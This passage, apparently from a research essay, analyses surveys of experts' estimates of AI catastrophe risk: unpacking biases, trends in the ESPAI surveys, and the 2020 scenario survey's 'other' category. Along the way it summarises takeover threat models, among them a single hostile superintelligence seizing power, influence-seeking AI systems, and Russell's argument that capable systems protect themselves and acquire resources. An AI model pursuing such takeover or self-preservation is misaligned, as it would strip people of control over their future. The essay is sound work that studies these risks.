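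Older experiments avoid this problem by changing only the description. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each kind of fault. One group saw six named kinds, such as battery and ignition trouble, and assigned about 8% to a final category, "all other problems". Another group saw only three of the six. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, since that category now included the three missing faults, but it was only 14%. They assigned most of the difference to the faults still listed. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Dividing one fault into two entries also raised its total share.

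Tversky and Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If A is a broad description that covers C and D without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(C) + s(D).

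Naming the parts of a category can raise its total estimated probability, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. In one experiment, students estimated a 58% probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Becker and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) in market prices, both in the laboratory and in the field, so financial stakes do not reliably remove the effect.

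Sloman and colleagues, however, found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004) that mentioning unusual examples of a category could lower the probability people gave to the whole category. A reader who hears first about a far-fetched path to catastrophe might likewise judge catastrophe less likely.

Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed a further mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, in which people start by dividing probability equally among the listed options and then adjust too little towards what they actually believe. Across five studies, answers were biased towards equal probabilities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed it.

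Suppose a respondent believes the risk is 10%, but her answers give one-tenth weight to an equal split among the listed options. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she answers 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. If the questionnaire lists four kinds of catastrophe beside "no catastrophe", an equal split would give catastrophe 80%, and her answers for the four kinds add up to 17%. A fifth kind raises the total only to 17.3%. On these assumptions, going from one general question to a list raises her total far more than adding another item to an already long list.

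So stated risk can rise after someone names a threat model even if nobody has learned anything about how dangerous AI is. The effect is most direct when a survey lists the new path as an option, as the 2020 specialist survey did with its scenarios. When a survey asks only about total risk, a respondent who has recently read about several paths may still go through them in her head. If she had overlooked real dangers when she gave a lower answer, the higher one corrects an omission. The experiments can't show whether one person's higher answer is a correction or an exaggeration, because nobody knows the right answer for AI the way a mechanic might for cars.

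### From marbles to catastrophes

The finding that people preserve ratios is the harder one to apply to AI. In the laboratory, people had proof that the new possibility was real, and they revised their estimates within minutes. A reader of an essay on gradual disempowerment gets an argument that she may reject, and she may not be surveyed for a year. The essay may also change her estimate of a sudden takeover, which would make her case more like the sprinkler case, where an old ratio changed.

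The surprises were also mild, because the Warwick participants already knew that marbles come in many colours. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a new colour is easy to fit into what people already understand, and they suggest testing more complex events, where people can't tell in advance what form a surprise might take. The probabilities were also larger. Even the rarest colour made up 12% of its urn, while many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by any one path at a few percent or less. An error of one percentage point in a 2% estimate changes a ratio by half.

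The effects of listing possibilities probably apply better to estimates of AI risk, since they have appeared with car faults, causes of death and market prices, and among experts as well as students. If knowing a subject weakens people's tendency to give each listed possibility an equal probability, that tendency may be strong for AI catastrophe, where even specialists have no past cases to learn from. The size of the effect is less certain, because a researcher who has argued about AI risk for years may have settled on a total probability that no new list would change, even though short lists can mislead experienced mechanics.

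## Repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers

Most researchers who answer ESPAI have no special interest in catastrophe. In the 2023 wave, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A change in this group's answers would suggest that ideas about AI risk had spread beyond the specialists who write about them.

### Who answered

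For the 2016 wave, the organisers invited recent authors from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. For the second wave, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they randomly split the 2021 authors from the same conferences with another survey team, contacted about 4,271 of them, and received 738 responses (17%). For 2023, they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 responses (15%), a somewhat lower rate than in 2016.

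In 2022, 73% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. AI Impacts also created a matched panel in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, or a similar one from 2019, and repeating the questions they had answered before. However, Grace and colleagues report trends based on whole samples rather than this panel.

At the end of October 2025, Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that results from the 2024 wave were "coming soon". *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* later presented them. Grace and colleagues report trends from 2016 to 2023.

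### What the organisers asked

The oldest risk question in the series concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", for which the organisers give the example of people flourishing more and more quickly. Below it come a moderately good outcome, a roughly neutral one and one that is "on balance bad". The worst is "extremely bad", and the example given is human extinction.

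The organisers gave an example of an "extremely bad" outcome but did not define the term, so in 2022 they added two questions with more precise wording. One asks how likely AI advances in general are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the other asks how likely human inability to control AI is to cause the same outcome. In 2023 they added a third question, which limits the first to "within the next 100 years".

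The older question measures risk given that HLMI will exist. The newer questions do not have this condition, so the first of them is the closest ESPAI comes to measuring total risk.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents giving it 0% | — | 25% | at most 36% |
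| Share giving it at least 10% | — | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving it at least 50% | 3% | 9% | — |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 36% is an upper limit, because 64% of the 2023 respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three waves, but it is a poor guide to whether opinion moved. People mostly answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. In 2022, about 268 of the 559 people who answered the question gave 10% or more. If a dozen others had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, but if all 268 had answered 90%, it would still have been 5%.

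Between 2016 and 2022, the mean probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes rose from 9% to 14%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share who put the probability at 50% or more tripled. If six more people in every hundred answer 50% instead of 5%, the mean rises by 2.7 points, so a pessimistic minority accounts for much of the increase.

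Machine-learning researchers' other answers also showed more worry in 2022 than in 2016. The average combined probability they gave to the two bad outcomes rose from 23% to 31%, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 69%. Newcomers to the field may account for some of the difference.

The forecast date for HLMI is more sensitive to small changes in answers than the median risk estimate is. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, so every answer affects the date. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Comparing this jump with the unchanged median for risk exaggerates the contrast, because rounding can hide a change in the median. Respondents could also expect HLMI sooner without thinking it more dangerous, since the "extremely bad" question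 is conditional on HLMI arriving, regardless of when.

### The fall between 2022 and 2023

The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in fourteen months, and the mean returned to its 2016 level. With 559 answers in one wave and 2,704 in the other, the ten-point drop is too large to be sampling error, but it could reflect differences in how the organisers ran the two waves.

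The expansion from two venues to six could explain the fall. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues report that these participants' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. However, their published comparison covers forecast dates, where the two groups differ by about three months for HLMI, and not risk. For the expansion to explain the whole fall, 48% of the NeurIPS and ICML group would need to have given a risk of at least 10%, compared with only about 24% of the other participants. A gap that wide seems unlikely given how closely the groups agree about dates. Grace and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, and splitting the risk answers by venue would show whether the expansion explains the fall.

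Another possible explanation for the fall is that some people quit the 2022 survey partway through. The analysis has no answer to the "extremely bad" question from 179 of the 738 respondents. If people who were unworried about AI were more likely to quit, the 48% is too high. In the most extreme case, where none of the 179 would have answered 10% or more, the figure for the whole sample would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall.

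The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points, but answers to the more precise questions added in 2022 barely changed. The mean probability that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. For the version about inability to control AI, the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%, respectively. Although only 311 people answered these questions in 2022, the two results together imply that the mean changed by no more than about three points in either direction.

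If the 2022 sample had been more worried than the 2023 sample, the answers to the precise questions should have differed too. The fall therefore probably reflects how people used the label "extremely bad" more than how dangerous they thought AI was. In support of this, the average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly, so some probability moved to the middle categories.

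A change in the questionnaire may have contributed. In 2023, the organisers asked half the respondents to rate a new list of dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned human extinction. Thinking about these harms first may have led some people to put more probability on "on balance bad". Comparing the two halves of the 2023 sample would test this explanation.

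The precise questions are therefore the better evidence for 2022 to 2023, and they suggest that estimates of catastrophe risk hardly changed that year, even though expected dates changed a great deal. These questions were not asked in 2016, so they can't confirm the earlier rise. There is reason to be cautious about that rise, because it was the same size as the later fall and came from the same question, but the answers about safety research support it.

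### Different wordings in the same wave

Nearly everyone in the 2023 wave answered the "extremely bad" question and one of the three more precise ones.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
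| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three precise questions mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. But the mean for the question about AI advances is nearly twice the mean for the "extremely bad" question. The question format may explain part of this gap. The laboratory research on listed options found that people's estimates tend towards an equal split, which would be 20% for each of five outcomes but 50% for a yes-or-no event.

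Survey estimates were higher for a catastrophe from inability to control AI than for one from AI advances of any kind, which is inconsistent because the first is a case of the second. When this happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it could be noise, or that people judge a scenario by how well it fits a familiar picture. The gap remained in 2023, at about three percentage points in the mean, with samples four to nine times larger, so noise is now an unlikely explanation.

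This comparison is the closest ESPAI comes to an experiment on the effect of naming a threat model. The organisers assigned the versions at random, and only one version named a path to catastrophe. Naming it raised the mean by a fifth and doubled the median, although respondents received no argument or evidence. This resembles the unpacking effect seen in laboratory studies. The comparison also shows that rounding can exaggerate a change as well as hide one.

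### Surveys outside the series

Two other surveys asked similar questions. One of them, Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, offered five outcomes much like ESPAI's but defined "extremely bad" as "existential catastrophe". Respondents gave that outcome an average probability of 18%, twice the ESPAI mean for 2016. The most-cited AI researchers in the sample averaged 8%, close to ESPAI's figure. The other groups included people attending a conference on artificial general intelligence, who had chosen to spend time on the subject. The difference between 18% in 2013 and 9% in 2016 therefore mostly reflects a change in who was answering.

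In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and they reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part. The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. The three-point difference from ESPAI is weak evidence that concern dipped in 2019 and then recovered, even though both surveys drew on the same conferences. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable. Even within a single ESPAI wave, wording affects the answers considerably.

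*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI wave, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different for their results to show a trend, and neither measures the probability of catastrophe.

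### Criticisms and replies

The 2023 results led to January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and to a critical Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headlines simplified the finding, because the 5% is a median and the questions cover more than extinction. Grace agrees that it isn't clear what respondents have in mind. Some described dangers other than extinction in their comments, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability they give.

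The most common objection is that worried researchers may be more likely to reply. Grace answers that 15% is a normal or high response rate for a survey of this size, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. Very few people left on reaching the extinction questions, since 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk.

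This is a good answer to the claim that activists produced the 5% figure. But it relies on the median, which can stay the same even when many answers change, so having too many worried respondents could still have raised the mean. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% on the precise questions.

Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. Women and people working in industry were underrepresented among the respondents, and researchers from Asia were too, to a lesser degree. Researchers from Asia gave a median of 10% on the precise questions, so their underrepresentation would, if anything, lower the estimates. A bias affects the trend only if it changes between waves. It could have changed as the survey became famous, although Grace points out that the median was already 5% in 2016, when few people had heard of AI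 Impacts.

Framing is a more serious problem, and Grace lists inconsistency between framings as a real limitation of the survey. In one experiment outside ESPAI, respondents who saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave extinction risks nearly six orders of magnitude lower than other respondents did. A critic could conclude that ESPAI's 5% really means "very small". Grace replies that someone with a tiny probability in mind would write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain if they meant a tiny number. She allows that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for small fractions of a percent. If so, ESPAI can't detect changes among the least worried, because a move from one in a million to one in a thousand would appear as 0% both times.

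Some critics suspect that the organisers want to please their funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing AI risk, paid for the research. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can't easily check her account of the incentives, but they can check the published questions and data, and the 2023 analysis plan, which the team registered in advance.

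Finally, AI researchers have no training in forecasting and no validated model to work from. Grace accepts that their answers are rough guesses but argues that they are still informative, because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because any policy on AI depends on somebody's guess. The objection matters less for measuring how beliefs changed, since an inaccurate estimate still shows what someone believed. But untrained respondents probably rely more on round numbers and react more to wording, which makes small changes harder to see.

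### What respondents knew about the threat models

ESPAI has never asked respondents which threat models they had heard of. The closest it has come to tracking a single scenario over time is a question, included in all three waves, about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a capable system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and that it will try to protect itself and acquire resources in order to do so. Respondents rated this problem less important in 2016 than in the later waves. In 2022, 58% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and in 2023, 54% did. Because the question measures importance and not probability, it doesn't show how much of the total risk respondents attribute to this scenario.

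The 2023 list of dangers came closer to later threat models. The organisers asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, near-full automation of labor "leaves most people economically powerless", which 47% considered a substantial or extreme concern. Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment, which includes economic powerlessness, fifteen months later. In another, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, which 73% considered a substantial or extreme concern. Many machine-learning researchers had therefore already considered something similar to the two threat models of 2025, and the new names would have refined an idea they knew. Grace and colleagues point out that the ratings can't separate how likely a scenario seems from how bad it would be.

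A response to a new threat model would be hard to detect in these data. Suppose that, between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a tenth of respondents had read about a new threat model and nobody else had changed their mind. With the sample sizes of those waves, the mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances would have had to rise by almost four percentage points to stand out from sampling error, which means those readers would have had to raise their estimates by nearly 40 points on average. If both waves had been as large as the 2023 one, the required increase would still have been about 18 points per reader.

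If the organisers asked respondents which threat models they knew, they could compare estimates from people who knew a given model and people who didn't within the same wave. People who have thought more about the subject already give higher estimates, perhaps because worry led them to read about it, and the organisers would have to account for this.

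## The 2020 scenario survey and its "other" category

ESPAI shows how likely machine-learning researchers think an AI catastrophe is, but not how they expect it to happen. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked specialists in AI safety and governance to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to estimate the probability of each of several causes. On average, respondents gave the catch-all option, "other scenarios", a higher probability than any named scenario.

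### Design

In August 2020, the organisers invited 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 75 replied, and the 56% response rate was far above ESPAI's. The organisers published a shortened version of the results in June 2021.

The survey also had a question about total risk. For the scenario question, the organisers chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions:

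- **"Superintelligence":** the rapid takeover by a single hostile AI system that Bostrom described.
- **Influence-seeking (Part 2 of "What failure looks like"):** the joint failure of many AI systems that Christiano described, which leaves humans extinct or permanently powerless.
- **Easy-to-measure goals (Part 1 of "What failure looks like"):** the slower failure that Christiano described, in which people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
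- **War:** developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between humans, who destroy their own future with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
- **Misuse:** one or more people deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the survey, illustrates easy-to-measure goals with a police robot. Its makers program it to reduce the crime rate, so it makes crimes harder to report.

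The organisers asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out some uninformed guesses, but it makes the averages harder to interpret.

### Scenario shares

| | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median share | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean share | 15% to 18% | 25% |
| Even division among six options | 16.7% | 16.7% |

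Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the averages were similar. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. Across the six options, this distance ranged from 9 to 18 points. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

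Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die).

Respondents in government and policy gave somewhat more probability to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, replacing one group with more of the other would change a scenario's average probability by only two or three points, so most of the disagreement must be among people who do similar work.

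The reported means add up to between 103% and 112%, although the shares of a single catastrophe should add up to 100%. Rounding could account for a small excess. The one-hour rule is another likely cause, because each mean may cover a different set of people. Suppose one respondent skips war and divides 100% among the other options, while another gives war 30%. The mean for war is then 30%, because the first respondent's blank doesn't count as zero. Some respondents may also have given answers that totaled more than 100% because they thought two scenarios could both happen.

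### Lower estimates for "Superintelligence"

Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues observe that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Many respondents must have entered the field when few other scenarios were prominent, so their answers are rare evidence of how specialists' estimates changed as new threat models appeared.

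The organisers cautiously suggest that this may be because respondents came to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, without finding the premises of "Superintelligence" any less plausible. For example, a researcher might think that a single system has a 30% chance of taking over if nothing else goes wrong beforehand. If she then decides that there is a 20% chance of a ruinous war before such a system exists, her probability of a takeover falls to 0.8 × 30% = 24%, even though her opinion of the takeover argument hasn't changed.

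A respondent who was thinking of the scenario's share of total risk, rather than its absolute probability, could also have lowered her answer because other dangers had been added to the total. This explains small falls more easily than large ones. If a researcher's share for "Superintelligence" fell from 60% to 12%, her estimate of total risk would have to rise from 10% to 50% for the absolute risk to stay at 6%. The published result gives only the direction of the changes, not their size.

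Some estimates would probably have fallen even if nobody had named another scenario. Many people join a field because an argument impressed them, so they start with unusually high estimates, and some later find weaknesses in the argument. Critics had also challenged the original takeover scenarios by 2020. In addition, respondents may have misremembered their earlier views, and the survey did not include people who had left the field. So although the 69% is good evidence that opinion moved away from "Superintelligence", it is weak evidence that the new threat models caused the change.

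### The pull of an even division

The means for the five named scenarios all lie within two points of 16.7%, which is an even share among six options. In laboratory studies, unsure people tend towards an even split, and these respondents were very unsure. However, 96% of them gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so at most three of the 75 can have split their probability evenly. The published figures are consistent with two explanations for the similar means. Many respondents may have leaned partway towards an even split, or strong and opposing opinions may have averaged out.

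The means are therefore poor evidence that specialists considered war about as likely a cause as a takeover. The same problem affects another result. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to "Superintelligence" and the two scenarios from "What failure looks like", and Clarke and colleagues concluded that concern about misaligned AI was still common but far from the only concern. An even division among the six options would also have given those three a combined 50%. If the organisers had presented Christiano's two failures as one scenario, an even division among the remaining five options would have given misaligned AI 40%.

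The tendency to divide probability evenly can't explain the high share for "other", because it would have pulled that share down towards 16.7%. If respondents gave an even division half the weight in their answers, a stated mean of 25% would correspond to an underlying belief of about 33% (0.5 × 33.3% + 0.5 × 16.7% = 25%).

### What "other" measures

Specialists gave much of the share for "other" to possibilities they already knew about, so it is not an estimate of how much they were missing. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments. Most of these scenarios had never appeared in public, and nobody had explored the rest in as much detail as the five on the list. Specialists were evidently aware of some threat models before anyone published them, so a threat model's publication date can be a poor guide to when a group became aware of it.

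Variants of the listed scenarios may have ended up in "other" too. "Superintelligence" requires a single system that gains power quickly, so one that took decades would fit none of the five descriptions exactly. The organisers' wide definition of an AI catastrophe covers a future in which people waste their potential by using AI too little, which isn't on the list either. A respondent who left misuse blank because they had never spent an hour thinking about it may have moved its probability to "other".

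What remains is recognised unawareness, the probability that a respondent gives to scenarios she suspects exist but can't describe. If *o* is her share for "other" and *k* is the part of it that she could describe, her recognised unawareness is

u = o − k.

Since *k* can't be negative, *u* can't be larger than *o*, so the answer for "other" is an upper limit on recognised unawareness. At least half of those who answered gave "other" 20% or less, so their recognised unawareness was no more than a fifth of their total risk. For someone who put the total risk at 10%, that is at most two percentage points. If she could have described scenarios that made up three-quarters of her "other" risk, the limit falls to half a point.

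Even this limit applies only to what people wrote down. A respondent might count an unimagined kind of takeover under "Superintelligence" because it seems close enough. She might also suspect that the list is incomplete but still assign too little probability to the missing scenarios, as most people did in the Heidelberg and Karlsruhe experiment when the organisers warned them about new balls.

No catch-all category can detect unrecognised unawareness, which is a person's failure to suspect that a possibility is missing. One respondent might give "other" 0% after searching for further scenarios for years and finding nothing plausible, while her colleague might give the same answer without ever having considered that the list might be incomplete.

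The share for "other" can also rise as a researcher becomes less unaware. If she thinks of three unpublished scenarios, she will probably give "other" a larger share. If somebody then publishes those scenarios and the organisers add them to the next questionnaire, her share for "other" will fall, although she has learned nothing new.

Clarke and colleagues take the high share for "other" as one reason to explore known scenarios in more detail and to search for new ones. The respondents' comments support writing up the scenarios they already had in mind. The case for searching for new ones depends on how much of the 20% given to "other" was for scenarios that no respondent could describe, which the survey did not measure.

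### Where later threat models would fit

The threat models named in 2025 could fit under scenarios the 2020 survey had already named, rather than under "other". AI-enabled coups fit the description of misuse, which Astral Codex Ten had illustrated in 2021 with a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever and with billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. Gradual disempowerment resembles the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, because people slowly lose influence over the future in both. But in gradual disempowerment, AI could replace people even if every system did what its owner wanted. A 2020 respondent who had foreseen it could reasonably have put it under either the easy-to-measure goals scenario or "other".

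*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a threat that is harder to classify. Harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could make one another worse until together they cause or constitute a catastrophe. A respondent who expected this would have had to choose "other" or divide one catastrophe among the several scenarios that contributed to it.

The organisers tried to limit such overlap. Their description of easy-to-measure goals excludes cases in which "Superintelligence" or influence-seeking also occurs, and their description of misuse excludes misuse within an AI-driven war. But the descriptions leave it unclear how to classify a case in which a terrorist deliberately builds a hostile superintelligence. This would be both misuse and a single system with hostile goals taking over the world.

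People disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion below the survey, one reader used the shares to compare the importance of different kinds of safety work. Clarke objected that respondents were very uncertain and that the scenarios overlapped. The reader replied that the overlap between the three scenarios about misaligned AI and the two about war and misuse didn't seem large. The outcomes do seem mostly distinct, but their causes seem to overlap more. Clarke gave the example that better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely, so someone who changed her mind about cooperation would have reason to revise her estimates of several absolute risks at once.

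Clarke also reported only weak correlations between people's answers for different scenarios, and suggested that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger ones. Weak correlations are hard to interpret anyway, because assigning more probability to one option leaves less for the others. If six equally variable options always add up to 100%, the average correlation between pairs is −0.2 even when the options are otherwise unrelated.

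Clarke and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. They regret naming one scenario after *Superintelligence*, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and say they would do many things differently in a second survey. They think their main findings hold despite these problems but advise readers to treat the findings as one piece of evidence among many.

### Other surveys and estimates

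No later survey appears to have repeated the question. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2022) collected answers from 107 specialists about total risk and 53 possible goals for AI governance, but not about scenario shares. In February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still included the question of which scenarios experts find most plausible in its list of gaps in existing data. The specialist survey of February 2026 came a little closer. In it, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, but such a preference depends on how neglected a problem seems as well as how probable it is.

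*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI risks. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 named risks over three rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They estimated each risk's probability of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate, assuming organisations and governments took no further measures, was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

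These figures can't be converted into scenario shares. If the 18 risks were mutually exclusive, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 180%, which is impossible. If they were independent, it would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates in these ways, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some catastrophes fit none of the categories neatly, but they provided no catch-all.

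The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the share of catastrophe risk that LEAP panel members attribute to AI. In May and June 2026, members estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, both from any cause and from AI. The organisers divided each member's estimate for AI by their estimate for any cause. The median expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if progress is slow. The remainder covers catastrophes without AI, so it does not measure the risk from unknown AI scenarios.

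Organisers could use the same method on paths to an AI catastrophe by asking for the total probability and the probability of each known path, then treating the difference as the residual. But people tend to give the parts of a category more combined probability than the whole, so some residuals would be negative. Attribution would also be a problem. Some LEAP members argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve it.

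In *The Precipice*, published a few months before the 2020 survey, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated unforeseen risks separately from "other" risks that he could name, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for the "other" risks. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the total from all causes at about 1 in 6, so the unforeseen risks made up about a fifth of it. If he had combined the two categories, as the 2020 survey did, they would have come to 5.3%, or about a third of the total. Readers who took 5.3% as his estimate for unforeseen risks would have been 60% too high.

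Ord's fifth matches the survey's median of 20% only by coincidence, since his figures cover every kind of existential risk. He also thought each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which would put unforeseen risks anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

In the same interview, Ord described a way to put an upper bound on the risk from natural dangers, including undiscovered ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If these dangers had posed a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. No similar bound is possible for advanced AI, because humans have no long record of living with it.

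Ord also suggested plotting the dates when people discovered each existential risk to see whether discoveries were becoming rarer, and he saw no particular sign that they were. A similar plot for AI threat models would include some named in 2025, but it would have to separate new outcomes from more detailed versions of old ones. Otherwise, the number of discoveries would depend on how finely authors divide the subject.

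### A better residual question

A new survey could separate the parts of "other" with a question such as this: "Suppose that AI has caused an existential catastrophe by 2100. How likely is it that the main cause was

- one of the scenarios on this list;
- a scenario that is not on the list but that you could describe now (please describe it);
- a scenario that you could not describe now?"

The organisers would need to define "main cause", for instance as the event after which recovery became impossible. They should require the three answers to add up to 100% and give respondents a separate way to mark a scenario they know little about, instead of leaving it blank. They should also accept "I can't give a number" for the last option, because Romanovskiy's argument against giving a catch-all a definite probability applies to it.

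Researchers could test how much the list affects the answers by omitting war for a random half of respondents. In that half, the share given to describable scenarios should rise by roughly the share that the other half gives to war. A much smaller rise would suggest that respondents overlook scenarios that aren't listed.

To learn about unrecognised unawareness, the organisers would have to survey the same people again after someone published a new threat model. They could ask whether respondents had counted it under a listed scenario, described it themselves, left room for it among the scenarios they couldn't describe, or never allowed for it at all. The descriptions from the earlier survey would partly check respondents' memories. The organisers could also ask respondents to forecast how many new threat models a panel of specialists will judge both distinct and plausible within five years.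 If the panel's count kept exceeding the forecasts, that would suggest respondents leave too little room for what they haven't thought of.

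## Surveys of total risk among AI safety specialists

People at a conference in 2008 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. In August 2020, the researchers who estimated the causes of such a catastrophe gave a median estimate of 10% for its likelihood. The two questions in a May 2021 survey had medians of 20% and 30%, and attendees of a summit in February 2026 gave 25%. The 2008, 2020 and 2026 figures suggest that concern grew as researchers named more threat models, but the 2021 results don't fit that pattern.

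| Date | Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction before 2100 | 5% | — |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 invited researchers | AI causes an existential catastrophe at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | The same researchers | AI causes one within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
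| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 invited people | Too little technical safety research makes the future drastically worse | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | The same people | AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended make the future drastically worse | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

### What the surveys asked

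*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the guesses of people at a conference in Oxford. Few of them are likely to have been AI specialists, since the conference covered every kind of global catastrophe. The respondents rated AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons as the joint most likely causes of extinction, and put the chance of extinction from any cause at 19%.

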